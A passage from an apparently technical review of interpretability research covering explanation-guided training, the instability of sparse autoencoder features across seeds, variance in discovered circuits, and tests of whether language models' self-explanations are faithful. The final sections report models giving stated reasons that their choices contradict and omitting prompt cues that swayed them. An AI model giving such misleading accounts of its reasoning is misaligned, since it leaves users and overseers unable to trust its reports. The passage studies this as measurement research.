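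The evidence comes from one small model and one task that allows a fair comparison. On a second task, comparing years, the robust model performed worse (0.442 against 0.671), so a smaller circuit there could simply mean that the model is worse at the task. The 2,000 connections in a circuit are also far too many for a person to read one by one.

### Does training on the right evidence make a model robust?

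Interpretability might also make models more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have gradients that match human perception and found that this made them significantly more robust to adversarial attacks.

Explanation-guided learning is a more direct version of the idea. People mark the part of each image that should matter, and training rewards the network for using it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this changes what a network relies on or only how its explanations look. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that often revealed the correct class: a coloured patch in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. In the hardest case, the shortcut was right for 95% of the training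 images. They measured robustness as accuracy on new images where the shortcut was random, which tests a shift in the data rather than an attack.

They compared four additions to the usual training loss, all based on the outline of the garment:

- **Sufficiency** trains the network to classify the garment with everything else removed.
- **Uncertainty** trains it to be unsure when the garment is missing.
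- **Invariance** penalises gradient scores outside the garment.
- **Alignment** rewards gradient maps that match the garment's outline.

The first two change the training images, and the last two act on the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility as the share of an attribution's total score that falls inside the garment. For fidelity, their word for faithfulness, they removed pixels step by step, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and recorded whether the predicted class survived:

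fidelity = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Lᵢ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged at step i when the lowest-scored pixels are removed first, and 0 otherwise. Mᵢ is defined the same way, but with the highest-scored pixels removed first. The last factor gives early steps the most weight. The table summarises the results for a convolutional network, with the largest average gains over ordinary training.

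| Type of guidance | Robustness | Plausibility | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the training images | Up to +4.8 points | Modest gains from sufficiency, none consistently from uncertainty | Often lower with sufficiency |
| Constrains the explanation | At most +1.6 points | Up to +14 points | Mixed, with some gains for gradient-based methods |

Training the explanation thus mostly improved the explanation's appearance. A small formula shows how this can happen. Let s be 1 if the shortcut patch is present and 0 if it is absent, let o be a feature of the garment, and suppose the network computes

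f = 3s² − 2s³ + 0.01 × o

The patch raises the output by 1, so it almost completely determines the result. But the derivative with respect to s is 6s − 6s², which is zero at s = 0 and s = 1. A gradient map would therefore attribute the result entirely to the garment, while satisfying invariance and alignment perfectly.

Sufficiency makes this harder, because the network has to classify images in which the shortcut is missing. It worked best for patches and for strongly correlated backgrounds, which the outline separates from the garment. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the garment. Tests showing only the garment or only the shortcut confirmed that sufficiency often made the network rely more on the garment. The accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight of each addition by its accuracy on the same test.

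With the background shortcut at 95%, sufficiency improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the garment, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods tested. One possible reason is that sufficiency trains the network on images filled in with an average colour. The fidelity test fills removed pixels with the same colour, so the network may have learned to cope with them. However, a version of the test that added noise instead led to similar conclusions.

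Dembinsky and colleagues suggest another reason, based on the patch shortcut at 95%. In that case, combining all four additions improved robustness, reliance on the garment and plausibility, but lowered fidelity. They think the training shifted the explanations towards the garment more than it shifted the network's behaviour, so the new maps missed some of the network's remaining sensitivity to other pixels. The original network's maps could be more faithful because they highlighted the patch.

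## Do the same standards apply to explanations of language models?

The same standards apply to language models, but researchers have to restate them because explanations of these models often take forms other than a list of scores for the input. An explanation may be a feature inside the network, a circuit (a set of internal connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour) or the model's own account of its reasons.

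| Explanation | Faithful if | Robust if |
|---|---|---|
| Internal feature | Changing it alters the output as its description implies | Another training run finds it again, and similar texts activate it |
| Circuit | It reproduces the behaviour without the model's other connections | New examples, wordings or settings lead to the same circuit |
| The model's own words | They help an observer predict its answers to related questions | Similar questions with similar answers get similar reasons |

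### Features that depend on the random seed

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers h, its internal state. A single number in this list often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to rewrite h as a combination of a few features:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z holds one activation per feature, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. In the common TopK version, σ keeps only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is the direction a feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², sometimes with a penalty on the activations. People then name a feature by reading texts that activate it.

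Training starts from random values set by a seed. If the features were the units the language model itself uses, changing the seed should not change them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same part of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features had clear and accurate descriptions, so a good description is weak evidence that another run would find the feature.

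Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears when an autoencoder is retrained with a different seed. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, and changed only the seed. For each feature in one autoencoder, they checked whether each of the other 95 had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that feature's decoder direction.

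The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few features were close to that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these groups stable and unstable. The 0.75 can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the two studies used different models and autoencoders, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match.

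Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by switching off random sets of features and feeding the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still barely changed the reconstruction and only modestly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable features did much more damage. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions for unstable features and 32% for stable ones.

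### The same space, divided differently

Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features do not match across runs, but the subspace they span together (a lower-dimensional part of the space of internal states) closely matches the subspace from other runs, so unstable features are not simply noise.

Suppose, for example, that one run finds three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), which are also perpendicular and of length 1. The highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so by the 0.7 rule no feature has reappeared, even though both sets span the same space.

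Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data, with 80 true features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a plane. Autoencoders recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This makes the explanation plausible for GPT-2, though Gerasimov and colleagues note it may not account for every unstable feature.

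They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random parameters, which has learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. Checking whether features reappeared therefore detected a failure that the description scores missed, much as the randomisation tests did for saliency maps.

### When the most important features are the least stable

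Even if unstable features have a low average effect, some can have large effects. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the performance of GPT-2 and other models. In five models, only 5–11% of the 50 most important features reappeared in another run, compared with 47–63% of all features.

They traced this to a few extremely large values inside the models, which cause between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the internal states to lie along a single direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct that direction in many ways. Suppose the first coordinate is the dominant direction and the second carries other content. One run might represent (10, 0) with a single feature, while another might add (5, 2) and (5, −2). If a researcher removes (5, −2), the reconstruction becomes (5, 2), which includes a content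 value of 2 that was not in the original state.

In four models, errors of this kind, which lie outside the dominant direction, accounted for 88–100% of the damage from removing a top-ranked feature. The feature seemed important largely because of how the autoencoder had split the signal, so the ranking was a poor guide to the language model.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In GPT-2, a penalty on activation size raised this share from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%.

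These results qualify those of Gerasimov and colleagues but do not overturn them. The features that split the dominant direction are only about 1% of the total, and across all features Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reappearance. Gerasimov and colleagues also rescaled the internal states before training, which may have weakened the dominant direction. But researchers often pick features from the top of an importance ranking, so an autoencoder's average stability is weak evidence that the features they use are stable.

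The dominant direction also distorts a standard measure of faithfulness. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction.

### Good reconstruction is not reproducibility

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well even when many of its features would still change with more training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with others trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction at 25 million tokens was close to the full-data result. For one TopK variant, 2% of features strictly matched those of the full-data version at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For an autoencoder with a penalty on activations, the shares at the same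 three sizes were 28%, 41% and 47%.

Checking stability by training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used six statistics from a single run on Pythia 70M to predict which features would reappear in other runs. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency alone. Surprisingly, features with many close neighbours were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Stability also depended heavily on k, with about 64% of features stable at k = 64 but only 3% at k = 256, where most features were rarely or never active.

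Features with matching directions do not necessarily have the same function. Lim and colleagues checked this and found that matched stable features were active on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studied a vision model, recommends also testing whether removing one feature of a pair has the same effect on the output as removing the other, and reporting how many pairs pass.

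Features also need to be stable across inputs. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) asked a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. People rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real examples, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. A feature named "harmful requests" that misses many harmful requests would be unreliable for detecting them. Average sensitivity was also lower in autoencoders with more features.

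### Circuits that change with the data

To find a circuit, researchers compare two prompts that call for different answers, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", which need a singular and a plural verb. They run the model on one prompt but replace the value on a single connection with its value from the other prompt. If the output changes a lot, the connection is important, and the most important connections form the circuit. Testing every connection this way takes too long for most models, so common methods estimate the effects from gradients.

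Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a verb form and naming a later year. They measured overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, and error as the share of prompts on which a circuit gives a different answer from the full model.

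| What changed | Mean overlap | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples drawn again from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 connections each with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 connections. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb task.

The method's settings could matter even more. On the year task in one Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with only three in common, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither could be preferred for its accuracy. On the name task, the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so they explained little.

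Some of this variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, a connection's effect still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The gradient estimates added noise, which often pushed the standard deviation above the mean. Better estimates can reduce this noise but not the real differences between prompts.

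Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. The average in their own experiments is well below 0.8. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that limited changes to the examples cannot alter the circuit, which is a stronger standard.

### Does each way of asking have its own circuit?

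Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate noise in the method from differences in the model. Their new scoring method produced circuits that were at least as consistent under resampling as those from the earlier gradient method, and often more consistent. But the wording of the prompt still affected the circuits. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 verb prompts written from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups.

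This looks inconsistent with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. One possible reason is that Méloux and colleagues found each circuit from a whole dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues examined single prompts. If a model uses connections A for half of the prompts and B for the rest, any large mixed dataset gives the circuit "A and B", which is very stable even though no prompt uses all of it. The verb task, where Wu and colleagues found this clear split, was also the one that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.

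Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, since endless phrasings need not mean endless circuits, and their clearest example had only two groups. But a circuit found in one sentence may still fail in another. In one case, they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

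They also show that a very poor faithfulness score on a single prompt may mean little. Like Elimadi, they divide the change in the circuit's output between the paired prompts by the change in the full model's output. Unfaithfulness is the distance of this ratio from 1. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the unfaithfulness is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. In their data, the most extreme scores usually came from dividing by such small changes.

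### What a claim about a mechanism needs

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could be a form of model evaluation if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim specifies a test that could prove it wrong. A reproducible claim holds across repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs. A predictive claim identifies inputs on which the model will fail, before anyone has seen it fail.

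In one of their examples, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and a neuron causes the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data was a man, the neuron might detect either doctors or men. The model infers gender from profession only in the first case, and examples like the training data cannot show which case is right.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish three kinds of claim that researchers often run together. Applied to the translation example, they are:

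| Claim | Evidence required | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Information is represented | Someone can read it from the model's internal state | A separate classifier can tell from the internal state that the sentence mentions a doctor |
| A component is causally relevant | Changing the component changes the output | Switching off the neuron makes "el" less likely |
| A component has a particular causal role | Tests rule out other accounts of what it does | The neuron responds to doctors who are women but not to men in other jobs |

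Each claim can be true without the next. A model may represent information that it never uses for a task. Switching off a component may change the output without revealing what the component computes. The test can also understate a component's importance, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for the loss.

The doctor example also shows why reproducibility alone is not enough. Every new sample from the same training data would confirm that the neuron responds to doctors, and only a sentence about a female doctor could refute that claim.

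### Do models explain themselves truthfully?

Users can ask a language model to explain its answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether these explanations help an observer predict the model's later answers. They turned records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, into yes-or-no questions. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Another language model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer a related question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. In most of the datasets, the related question came from a real record that differed from the original in at most two features.

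The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 30%. The tests covered 7,000 pairs of questions, 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and five predictors. Every model's explanations improved predictions on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The results were similar when predictors received the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

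An explanation might help only because it contains sensible reasoning about the subject. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
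| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations were consistently better than those from other models, and they take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is small. Explanations from an outside model that knew only the question and the answer provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it doesn't depend on a model's access to its own reasoning.

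The same experiment found many unfaithful explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, three of the ten models for which they list results.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which that principle can't explain. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

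Random variation in the answers explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3 32B, the measured gain was 35.6%, while a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%.

### How an explanation can be useful and unfaithful

Explanations can improve predictions on average and still mislead in some cases. Suppose a predictor is right about 80 of 100 related questions without explanations. If the explanations correct ten of its mistakes and cause four new ones, it is right about 86. This is a gain of 30%, because its errors fall from 20 to 14. A positive average gain therefore does not protect a person who relies on one explanation from being misled by it.

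Another type of test adds a cue to the prompt that pushes the model towards an answer, then checks whether the model mentions the cue. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) uses this test. Suppose a model decides loan applications mainly by income, but also tends to agree with any suggestion in the prompt, and explains its decisions by income alone. The explanation predicts the model's answers well if the related questions vary only in income, but fails if they vary only in the suggestion. As with infidelity, the result depends on which changes the tester makes.

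Mayne and colleagues object that planted cues sway newer models less often, so these tests are becoming less informative. Their own test avoids that problem, but it measures the average case in settings where the model has no obvious incentive to hide anything. Gains also varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, so a high score in one area does not guarantee a high score in another.

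### Which level should stay the same?

Even when subspaces reappear, single features often do not. Hu and colleagues suggest the same may be true of circuits. They cite 2024 studies in which the algorithm a model followed stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. They propose treating the level of description as a hypothesis and looking for the level at which the description stays the same. Paulo and Belrose reach a compatible view of autoencoder features, which they regard as a useful way to divide up a model's internal states but not a definitive list.

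Broader descriptions are easier to keep stable, but they explain less. At the extreme, every run would recover the entire space of internal states, which explains nothing. In Gerasimov and colleagues' data, the unstable features spanned the equivalent of about 60% of all dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would contain 60% of the squared length of a typical direction. The match between runs was better than that, but identifying a subspace is still much less specific than identifying a feature.

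An algorithm can be a more informative explanation than a circuit. One proposed algorithm for completing a sentence with the right name is to find all the names, remove any that occur twice and output the one that remains. Finding different circuits for different templates would not refute this proposal, since a model could carry out the same steps in two places. Getting the right name doesn't confirm it, so a researcher would need to change an intermediate result, for instance by making the model treat a repeated name as new, and check that the output changes as it would under the proposed algorithm.

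The level that must stay stable therefore depends on the claim. A researcher who says that a particular feature is one of the model's basic units needs to find it again with other seeds. A researcher who uses a feature only to steer a particular model needs the effect to hold across prompts, but doesn't need another autoencoder to divide the space the same way. A claim about an algorithm needs to hold when prompts are reworded and, if it is meant to cover other models, across new training runs.
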